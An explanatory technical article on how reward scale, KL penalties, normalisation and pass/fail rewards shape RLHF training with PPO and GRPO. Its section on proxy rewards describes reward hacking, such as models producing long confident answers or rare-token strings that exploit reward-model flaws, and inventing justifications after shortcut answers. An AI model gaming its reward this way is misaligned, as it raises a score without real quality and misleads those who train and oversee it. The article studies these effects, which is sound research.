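# Reward scale, discontinuities and proportionality in reinforcement learning from human feedback

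## How a reward becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. After this training it continues whatever text it receives, but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF uses many such choices to give answers a numerical score, called the reward, and then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and the RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among the others trained with the method.

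During reinforcement learning, everything the model learns comes from a single number, the reward. Better answers should get higher rewards, but the model's behaviour also depends on how far apart the rewards are, whether they rise steadily or in steps, and how a designer adjusts them afterwards.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard method comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and each ranking yielded up to 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced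 so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the imitating model to produce answers with high scores. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise choice. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ is then

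$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two answers have equal scores, judges should split evenly between them. With a lead of 1 point, 73% of judges should prefer the higher-scoring answer, rising to 88% with a lead of 2 and 98% with a lead of 4. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below.

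The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no predicted preference, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. It measures how reliably people prefer an answer, not how much better the answer is. For example, nearly everyone will prefer a correct sum to the same sum with a harmless typing error, so the score gap may be large even though the error matters little.

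The judgements are noisy too. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of the labellers and tested them on the remaining fifth, the models predicted that fifth's preferences just under 70% of the time.

### What the training maximises

In reinforcement learning the thing that acts is called the policy. Here the policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution π over possible answers to a prompt. The designers want answers with high reward, but they also want to keep the fluency and knowledge that the model had before. So they keep a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

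$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Here the divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the policy than under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

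*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, used β = 0.05 in most of its experiments. At that setting, making an answer ten times more likely incurs a penalty of 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12 points of reward. If each of the 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely, and the penalty is 0.49 points. The change is worthwhile only if the answer scores at least half a point more than what it replaces, which depends on the units of the reward. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, in which the reward appears only after division by β.

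The same paper lowered β to 0.0325 for its largest reward models (70 billion parameters) because training went better with a lighter penalty. The lighter penalty did not help with smaller reward models. The paper's explanation is that a more accurate reward model is harder to exploit, so the policy can safely move further from its starting point.

### From score to update

Training runs in a loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the family of algorithms in question, the policy-gradient methods, to a product of two factors:

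$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters θ to make the answer $y$ more likely. The factor $A$ is the advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than expected. If the policy usually earns 2.0 on a prompt, an answer that earns 3.5 has an advantage of +1.5 and the update makes it more likely. An answer that earns 1.0 has an advantage of −1.0 and becomes less likely. A larger advantage, whether positive or negative, produces a stronger update.

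In the simplest case, a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability; one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. The expected reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. In the usual parametrisation, each answer has a number, and the difference between the two numbers sets the odds. One step of size 1 along the average gradient then raises the probability of the better answer from 50% to 62%. The expected reward is now 0.62, so the better answer's advantage falls to 0.38 for the next step.

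Subtracting the expected reward leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and removes much of the noise. Without it, a reward model whose scores all lay near 100 would raise the probability of every sampled answer, and training would need many samples to separate good answers from bad ones. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic is another large model, which predicts the reward still to come at each token of an answer. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from a copy of the reward model. PPO also clips its updates. It computes the ratio between an answer's new probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. Once that ratio has left a set range, say 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that improves the training objective, the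 gradient for that answer drops to zero. Clipping restrains how far one batch of data can move the policy, but it does not change the reward, and the policy can still change a lot over many batches.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does away with the critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of PPO that needs less memory, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Write $\mu$ for the average of these rewards and $s$ for their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. The advantage of answer $i$ is then

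$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

The algorithm compares each answer's score with the mean score of its group. If four answers score 4, 3, 3 and 2, the mean is 3 and the differences are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The algorithm then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, a step known as group normalisation, to get each answer's advantage. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whereas PPO's critic allows the advantage to vary from token to token.

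PPO and GRPO also apply the KL penalty in different places. In the usual implementations, as Lambert describes them, PPO subtracts it from the reward before computing the advantage, while GRPO includes it as a separate term in the objective. GRPO's division by the standard deviation therefore rescales the reward but not the penalty.

### Learned rewards and rule-checked rewards

A reward can come from code instead of people's preferences. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, or a program with tests, a few lines of code can check the result and return 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wolfe points out in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that the training loop is the same in both cases and only the origin of the reward differs. Practitioners usually use PPO with learned rewards and GRPO with rule-checked ones, though either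 algorithm works with either kind. DeepSeek used a mixture of both kinds of reward in the final stage of training its reasoning model R1.

An experiment on rule-checked mathematics can therefore be good evidence about what an algorithm does to a reward of a given size, but it is weaker evidence about preference training as a whole. Preference training uses a learned score, which varies continuously and has errors that nobody has catalogued, whereas a rule often gives only two values and people can read it. Many developers also drop the KL penalty when a rule does the scoring, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does in training a model to use tools for mathematics. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective ties the policy to its starting point.

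Rules can also miss flaws in the reasoning. If a rule checks only the final answer, a model trained on it may find the answer by a shortcut and then make up a justification.

### Proxy reward and reward hacking

The algorithm maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality the designers care about but cannot measure directly. In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model's score. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving that quality, or while lowering it. Lambert gives two examples: long, confident answers that score well but help no more than shorter ones, and strings of rare tokens that score highly because of flaws in the reward model. In a typical run with reward hacking, quality at first improves with the score, then peaks and falls as the score keeps rising.

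Reward hacking is a problem with what the score measures. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, because a policy that hacks its reward may score just as well on prompts it was not trained on.

Formal definitions of reward hacking vary, and the choice matters when reward scale is in question. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as a proxy reward that greatly exceeds the true reward for some action. This definition suits Bradley–Terry scores poorly because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score would make every answer count as hacked without changing any preference or optimal policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts an optimised policy as hacking its proxy if it does worse on the true reward than a base policy did. In the paper's traffic simulation,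 self-driving cars rewarded for average speed block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, but the cars on the ramps stand still, and the overall result is worse than with ordinary human driving.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the earliest and strictest formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they prove that almost no proxy qualifies. If all random mixtures of behaviour are possible, a proxy that orders policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant.

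Getting the ranking of answers right is no protection. Suppose that answers A, B and C are truly worth 0, 1 and 10, and that the proxy gives them 0, 9 and 10. The order is perfect. Now compare a policy that answers C 80% of the time and A otherwise with one that always answers B:

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| C 80% of the time, A 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Always B | 9 | 1 |

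Moving from the upper row to the lower raises the proxy and destroys most of the value. This happens entirely because of the spacing of the scores, which puts B almost level with C. An optimiser that fully maximised the proxy would settle on C and do no harm, but the KL penalty is designed to keep training well short of that point. How bad this is in practice is an empirical question, since the theorem establishes only that harmful moves exist, not how often training makes them.

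### Two kinds of discontinuity

Even when the reward function is fixed, the reward can jump as answers improve. Suppose a grader marks essays from 0 to 100, and the reward is 1 for marks of 60 or more and 0 otherwise. Raising an essay's mark from 59 to 60 earns the entire reward, and raising it further to 95 adds nothing. This pass mark is the simplest case of a banded reward, which stays constant within ranges of quality and jumps at the boundaries.

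A policy jump is a large change in the best policy after a small change in the reward function. Suppose answer A earns 1.00 and answer B earns 0.99. With no KL penalty, the best policy always gives A. Raising B's reward by 0.02, to 1.01, makes the best policy always give B instead. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses these jumps mathematically and traces them to ties and near-ties between the best actions. The best achievable reward always changes smoothly, in this example from 1.00 to 1.01, so a team that watched only its reward curve would hardly notice the change in behaviour.

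Xu assumes throughout that the reward is a continuous function, yet the best policy can still jump. A pass mark makes the reward jump but need not make the policy unstable. If exactly one answer passes, adding 0.01 to the reward of any other answer does not change the best policy. Pass marks and unstable policies do tend to occur together, because a pass mark gives every passing answer the same reward and so creates many ties.

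Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for varied choices, makes the best policy change gradually again but also makes it more random. The KL penalty has a similar effect. With β = 0.05 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the same revision moves the best policy's share of A from 55% to 45%. With β = 0.001, the best policy goes from almost always giving A to almost always giving B.

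## What sets the scale of a learned reward, and what changing it does

The scores of a reward model have no natural unit. Human comparisons determine some of their properties, and the rest depend on how long the reward model trained and how its developers regularised it. The scale of the scores affects the policy because the optimiser weighs them against a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient. Two reward models that rank every answer in the same order therefore produce different policies if one model's scores are twice as spread out as the other's.

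### What comparisons fix and what they leave open

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences between answers to the same prompt, a developer could add a constant to all the scores for one prompt and a different constant for every other prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, proves that the predicted preferences and the loss stay exactly the same, because the term $b(x)$ cancels in each comparison. If a piece of code scores 6 and a poem responding to a different prompt scores 2, that is no evidence that the code is better. The network has to give each prompt some baseline score, but the labels provide no check on whether those baselines make sense.

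Multiplying the scores, however, changes the predicted preferences. Doubling a gap of 1 raises the prediction from 73% to 88%, and we can check against data which is closer to the truth. If many judges compared every pair, the gap between two answers would settle at the log-odds of their votes, which is 2.2 for a 90% majority and 4.6 for 99%. The scale is therefore larger when judges are more consistent.

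InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, each labeller would have to pick the favoured answer 84% of the time to produce that agreement, which implies a typical reward gap of 1.65 points between the two answers. If clearer instructions raised agreement to 90%, the gap would be 2.9 points, nearly doubling the reward scale without any change in the answers.

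### Why the scores spread during training

Preference datasets often contain just one label per pair, so the observed preference rate for each pair is 100%, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. A network large enough to memorise the labels can therefore always lower its loss by widening the reward gap between the two responses. The loss on a correctly ordered pair is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4.

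Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, prove a version of this for losses that use graded preferences. Once the model fits every training example, scaling everything up always lowers the loss, so no finite solution minimizes it. The same argument works for the plain Bradley–Terry loss, because the loss on each correctly ordered pair falls as the gap between its two rewards grows.

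Wrongly ordered pairs limit the scale of the reward, because the loss on each one grows roughly in proportion to the gap between its two scores. Suppose every gap has size 1 and the model orders a share $q$ of its training pairs correctly. The loss is then lowest when the scores are multiplied by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 0.85 at 70% accuracy, 2.9 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. Repeated passes through the data raise training accuracy and so spread the scores out, even if the model gets no better on new pairs. Most developers train reward models for a single pass to avoid overfitting, according to the RLHF Book, and this also limits the spread.

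Regularisation can limit the reward's scale more deliberately. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted preferences that converge to 100% as a common failure of Bradley–Terry training. To counter this, it adds to the reward model's own loss a penalty that gets steeper as a prediction approaches certainty.

A reward model computes its score by multiplying the network's final internal state, a vector, by a set of learned weights, so a longer vector in the same direction gives a more extreme score. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) find that the lengths of these vectors spread out too much during training, and they identify this as the main reason that reward models fail on unfamiliar prompts and answers. They add a penalty that pulls the sum of the rewards in each training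 batch towards zero, which restrains extreme scores.

With reward models of 8 billion parameters, the penalty improved accuracy on difficult comparisons by more than 5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, policies trained on these reward models wrote answers that were 40% shorter, and their win rate rose by 7%. This is fairly good evidence that extreme scores harm the policies trained on them, though the penalty may also have improved the ranking of answers, so the gain may not come from the scale alone.

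Afsharrad and colleagues trained a plain Bradley–Terry model for eight passes and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. The model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. A 20-point gap corresponds to odds of nearly 500 million to one, which no set of human labels could support. Their own method made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5 and none above 2.5. However, the gaps appear to be in each model's own units, and their method penalises large scales, so some of the reduction in the gaps may come from a smaller unit.

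### How strength of preference gets lost

People who compare two answers can often say how much better one is. Annotators for the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets graded pairs on a seven-point scale, from significantly worse to significantly better. The standard practice is to discard the grade and record only which answer was better.

If the preferred answer currently leads by $d$ points, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the two scores apart with strength $1-\sigma(d)$. That is 0.5 when the scores are level, 0.27 at a lead of 1 and 0.02 at a lead of 4. The strength depends only on the lead, so a pair in which one answer recommends a dangerous drug dose gets the same push as a pair with the same lead in which one answer has a slightly nicer last sentence. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the loss for this uniform treatment, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*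 (2026) adds that the loss has no way to record a tie.

The labels still carry some information about the strength of a preference, because annotators disagree more about close pairs. A network trained on many similar close pairs will therefore get conflicting labels and learn a small reward gap. But the size of that gap reflects how much annotators agree, not how much is at stake.

Meta's Llama 2 chat models of 2023 put the grade back into the loss as a margin $m$, which the preferred answer had to win by:

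$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big).$$

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, a pair needs a gap of 4 points to have the same loss as a pair with no margin and a gap of 1 point. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less after the data was scaled up.

A soft-label loss instead treats the grade as a probability. "Significantly better" might mean that 95% of judges would choose the answer, and "negligibly better" that 65% would. Each grade then has a definite best reward gap, the log-odds of its probability. The table compares the Llama 2 margins with one set of soft labels that Afsharrad and colleagues cite.

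| Grade | Margin | Gap needed for a loss of 0.31 | Soft label | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 4 | 95% | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 3 | 85% | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 2 | 75% | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 1 | 65% | 0.6 |

A margin raises the score gap a pair has to reach but sets no upper limit, so a network that memorises its labels will still keep pushing the scores apart indefinitely. Soft labels limit the gap, because any gap beyond the target increases the loss.

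Other developers multiply the loss on each pair by the strength of the preference, without requiring a minimum gap between the two rewards. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained its reward models this way, citing earlier results in which the weighted loss beat both the plain loss and the loss with a margin. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 1, 3 and 10 and calls them margins, although they multiply the loss rather than set a minimum gap. A weight of 10 makes a strong pair's gradient ten times larger, so its gap widens sooner, and the pair takes priority when the network cannot satisfy every pair, but the weight doesn't specify how wide the gap should end up.

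All these numbers come from a designer's intuition about, for example, whether "significantly better" should be worth three or ten times as much as "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues instead use a model that learns cut-points on the score difference from the data, along with the scores themselves. A difference between 0.4 and 1.3, for instance, might correspond to "slightly better". A penalty on the size of the cut-points prevents the runaway growth described above.

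Tests of three language models on two datasets produced no clear winner. The best version of the new method had the highest average on RewardBench in three of the six model-dataset combinations. Among the older methods, the weighted loss had the highest average in three combinations, the soft-label loss in two and the margin loss in one.

The case for learned cut-points is stronger when the task is to predict the grade itself. On 448 unseen pairs, the method predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one step 73% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted cut-points to the scores of a reward model already trained with a margin loss, the figures were only 16% and 49%. So even a reward model with strength of preference in its loss had learned score gaps that tracked that strength rather poorly. These tests covered only reward models, so they don't show how much a policy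 would gain from the better gaps.

### The best policy for a given scale

Suppose now that the reward model is finished and the policy maximises its score minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the best policy, define a candidate that multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

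$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The quantity $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, it follows that

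$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes nothing here, as in the Bradley–Terry loss. Multiplying the scores by $c$ has the same effect as dividing β by $c$.

Take two answers that the reference model gives equally often, with a reward gap of 1:

| β | Reward gap | Gap divided by β | Best policy's share for the better answer |
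|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 99.995% |

At β = 1, moving from 73% to 100% would raise the reward by 0.27 and the penalty by 0.58, so the policy stays at 73%. At β = 0.1, the same move would raise the penalty by only 0.06.

The 73% at β = 1 is also the share of judges who prefer the better answer. If the starting policy is equally likely to give either answer, a policy trained on a Bradley–Terry reward at β = 1 gives each answer as often as judges prefer it. A smaller β exaggerates the majority view, because the policy's odds are the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.05, a typical setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a 51% to 49% split among judges becomes 69% to 31% in the policy, and a 73% majority becomes near-certainty.

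The exponential also multiplies the odds of answers that the reference model almost never gives. Suppose the reference model's odds of producing a strange string of tokens rather than an ordinary answer are one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores the string 1 point higher. With β = 0.1, the best policy produces the string 2% of the time, but doubling the spread of the scores raises this to 99.8%.

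The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If extra passes through the preference data triple the gaps between scores without changing their ranking, a β of 0.05 has the same effect that 0.017 had before. Copying β from another paper therefore reproduces that paper's setting only if the two reward models have the same scale.

### Where the equivalence breaks down in practice

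The exact formula describes the end of a perfect optimisation. Real runs stop much earlier, and the path they take depends on the reward scale in other ways. Multiplying the reward by $c$ turns the objective into

$$c\,r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(r - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

Compared with dividing β by $c$, this also makes the whole objective, and its gradient, $c$ times larger.

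In the two-answer example, one step of size 1 moved the better answer from 50% to 62%. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, where the KL penalty has no gradient, so lowering β from 1 to 0.1 doesn't change this first step. Multiplying the rewards by ten instead takes the better answer to 99.3%. Both changes have the same final optimum, but the two models would be quite different if training stopped after one step.

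Dividing the learning rate by ten would make the two runs identical again. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, does roughly this automatically by dividing each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If the reward scale changes during a run, Adam takes time to adjust.

PPO's critic also has to adjust when the reward scale changes, because it predicts rewards in their current units. Suppose the critic started as a copy of the reward model, as InstructGPT's did, and someone then multiplied the rewards by ten. For an answer with an original score of 2, the critic would predict about 2 and the policy would receive 20. The advantage would be about +18, even if the answer were average. Until the critic caught up, PPO would make nearly every answer with a positive score more likely. Errors ten times as large also make the critic's squared-error loss a hundred times as large,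 which can dominate the policy's loss if the critic and policy share parameters.

Clipping, by contrast, hides some of the effect of changing the reward scale. It applies a limit to the ratio between new and old probabilities, and this limit doesn't depend on the reward scale. With a limit of 1.2, the better answer in the example receives no further push once its probability passes 60%, however large its advantage. A larger reward mostly brings the policy to that limit sooner, although a single big step can still go past it.

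So the reward scale and β are interchangeable for predicting the policy that training would eventually reach, but much less so for predicting where a particular run will stop.

### Whitening and running normalisation

Since the raw scale is arbitrary, many PPO implementations standardise it. Whitening subtracts the mean of a batch and divides by its standard deviation. Running normalisation does the same with averages collected over the whole run, so that one unusual batch does not redefine the unit:

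$$\tilde r = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{run}}}{s_{\text{run}}}.$$

Standardising rewards makes it easier to reuse settings across reward models and gives the critic a stable range to predict. Reward centring is a milder version that only subtracts the running mean.

The effect on the KL penalty depends on where the division takes place. If the code normalises the reward model's scores before subtracting the penalty, dividing the scores by $s$ has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by $s$. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 early in training, a β of 0.05 acts like 0.1 in the original units. As the policy settles into a narrower range of answers, the standard deviation may fall to 0.5, and the same β then acts like 0.025, a quarter of its earlier strength. Running averages slow this drift, and measuring the standard deviation once, on the reference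 model's answers, prevents it.

Other implementations whiten the advantages, after PPO has subtracted the penalty from the reward. This scales both by the same factor, which keeps the balance between them and standardises the size of the update. Multiplying the rewards by ten then has nearly the same effect as making β ten times smaller, as the formula predicts.

Subtracting a batch mean can also leave each prompt's arbitrary reward level in the training signal. Suppose that all answers to one prompt score about 8 and all answers to another score about 2. Subtracting the overall mean of 5 leaves them at about +3 and −3. An accurate critic removes these levels by predicting them. Without one, the algorithm would reinforce every answer to the first prompt and discourage every answer to the second, good or bad. GRPO's group normalisation avoids this by comparing only answers to the same prompt.

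### Why a well-ordered reward can still train slowly

Standardising a whole batch does not change the relative spacing of the scores within it. A reward model's scores may vary widely overall but be nearly equal for the answers that a particular policy writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the policy then learns slowly, however accurately the model ranks answers.

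The central quantity is reward variance, the variance of the reward over answers that the policy samples for a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two such answers. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the right order, so it does not depend on the size of the gaps.

Suppose a reward model gives three ordinary answers 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 points and gives gibberish −5. A competent policy that writes only the three ordinary answers, equally often, has a reward variance of less than 0.0001 and gets almost no gradient. With the same reward model, a weak policy that writes gibberish half the time has a reward variance of about 12 and learns quickly.

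Razin and colleagues prove three results, with rewards confined to a fixed range:

- The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound covers both the proxy reward and the true one.
- For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it fast. The inaccurate model gives a high score to a single good answer and may get nearly everything else wrong.
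- Some pairs of reward models swap places depending on the policy, so that each works quickly for one family of starting policies and arbitrarily slowly for another.

The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. The comparisons between reward models also assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. These comparisons prove that such cases exist, but experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary reward models resemble them.

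In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of comparisons that came from the starting policy's answers. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking exactly but moved the scores closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale, then used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

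| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Half of them | 0.555 | 64% |
| None of them | 0.314 | 59% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |
| The true reward itself | 0.256 | 100% |

Training with the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to be an extreme case, so their exact values deserve little weight.

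For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. High variance makes training fast, and the true reward had less variance than any of the five trained models. But accuracy determines whether training goes in a useful direction. With longer training, the gains from an imperfect model levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse through reward hacking. Accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less movement away from the starting policy.

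Another experiment used four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies. The best reward model varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward. The true reward did not rise to match, because RM-Gemma-2B ranked outputs poorly.

Multiplying the rewards would raise their variance (doubling them quadruples it), but it would enlarge the noise in the gradient estimate as much as the signal. The estimate is noisy because training uses a limited number of sampled answers. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, rescaling did not change the pattern of results. It also cannot help the competent policy in the example above, because rewards of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 would still be nearly tied relative to the rest of the scale.

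That policy would learn faster if the rewards for the answers it actually writes were further apart. Razin and colleagues suggest larger margins in reward-model training as one possibility, and regard the best method as an open question. Wider gaps would also push the best policy further from the reference model at the same β, so a team that adds a margin to speed up learning should expect to retune the penalty as well.

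## How normalising within a group of answers removes scale

The competent policy in the last example got almost no gradient because its answers scored 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02, which is nearly a tie. GRPO would give the same policy a full-sized update, because group normalisation rescales whatever differences a group contains to a standard size. The three scores have a mean of 2.01 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so their advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. This fixes the slow learning if the reward model has ranked the answers correctly, but if the differences of a hundredth of a point are noise, the policy learns the noise just as quickly.

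### The arithmetic of the advantage

Take two prompts with four answers each:

| Step | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.50, 0.50, 0.52, 0.52 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Differences from the mean | −0.01, −0.01, +0.01, +0.01 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Advantages | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

The reward gap is 50 times larger for the second prompt, yet the advantages are identical. The same thing happens whenever one set of rewards is a stretched or shifted copy of another. If every reward $r_i$ becomes $a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive, the mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a s$, so

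$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A typical value is 0.000001, which would shrink the first prompt's advantages by 0.01 per cent.

Normalising preserves the relative spacing of rewards within a group. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 become −0.82, −0.59 and +1.41, so the second answer stays close to the first and far behind the third. But the results can't be compared between prompts, because the average squared advantage is exactly 1 in every group whose rewards differ, however large or small the differences are. A group of two loses even the spacing, because the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1.

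An answer's advantage also depends heavily on which other answers the policy sampled. If a fourth answer scoring −5 joins the group of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02, the three good answers get advantages of 0.574, 0.577 and 0.581. The gap between their highest and lowest advantages falls from 2.45 to less than 0.01.

### Pass/fail rewards

Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a share $p$ of the group passes. The mean is $p$. The variance is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the two advantages are

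$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{0-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

| Share that passes | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +9.95 | −0.10 |
| 10% | +3 | −1/3 |
| 50% | +1 | −1 |
| 90% | +1/3 | −3 |

At a pass rate of $p = 0.1$, the one pass in a group of ten gets an advantage of +3 and each of the nine fails gets −1/3. These numbers would be the same if a pass earned 1,000 points instead of 1, because the advantage depends on how rare a pass is in the group, not on how much the designer values it.

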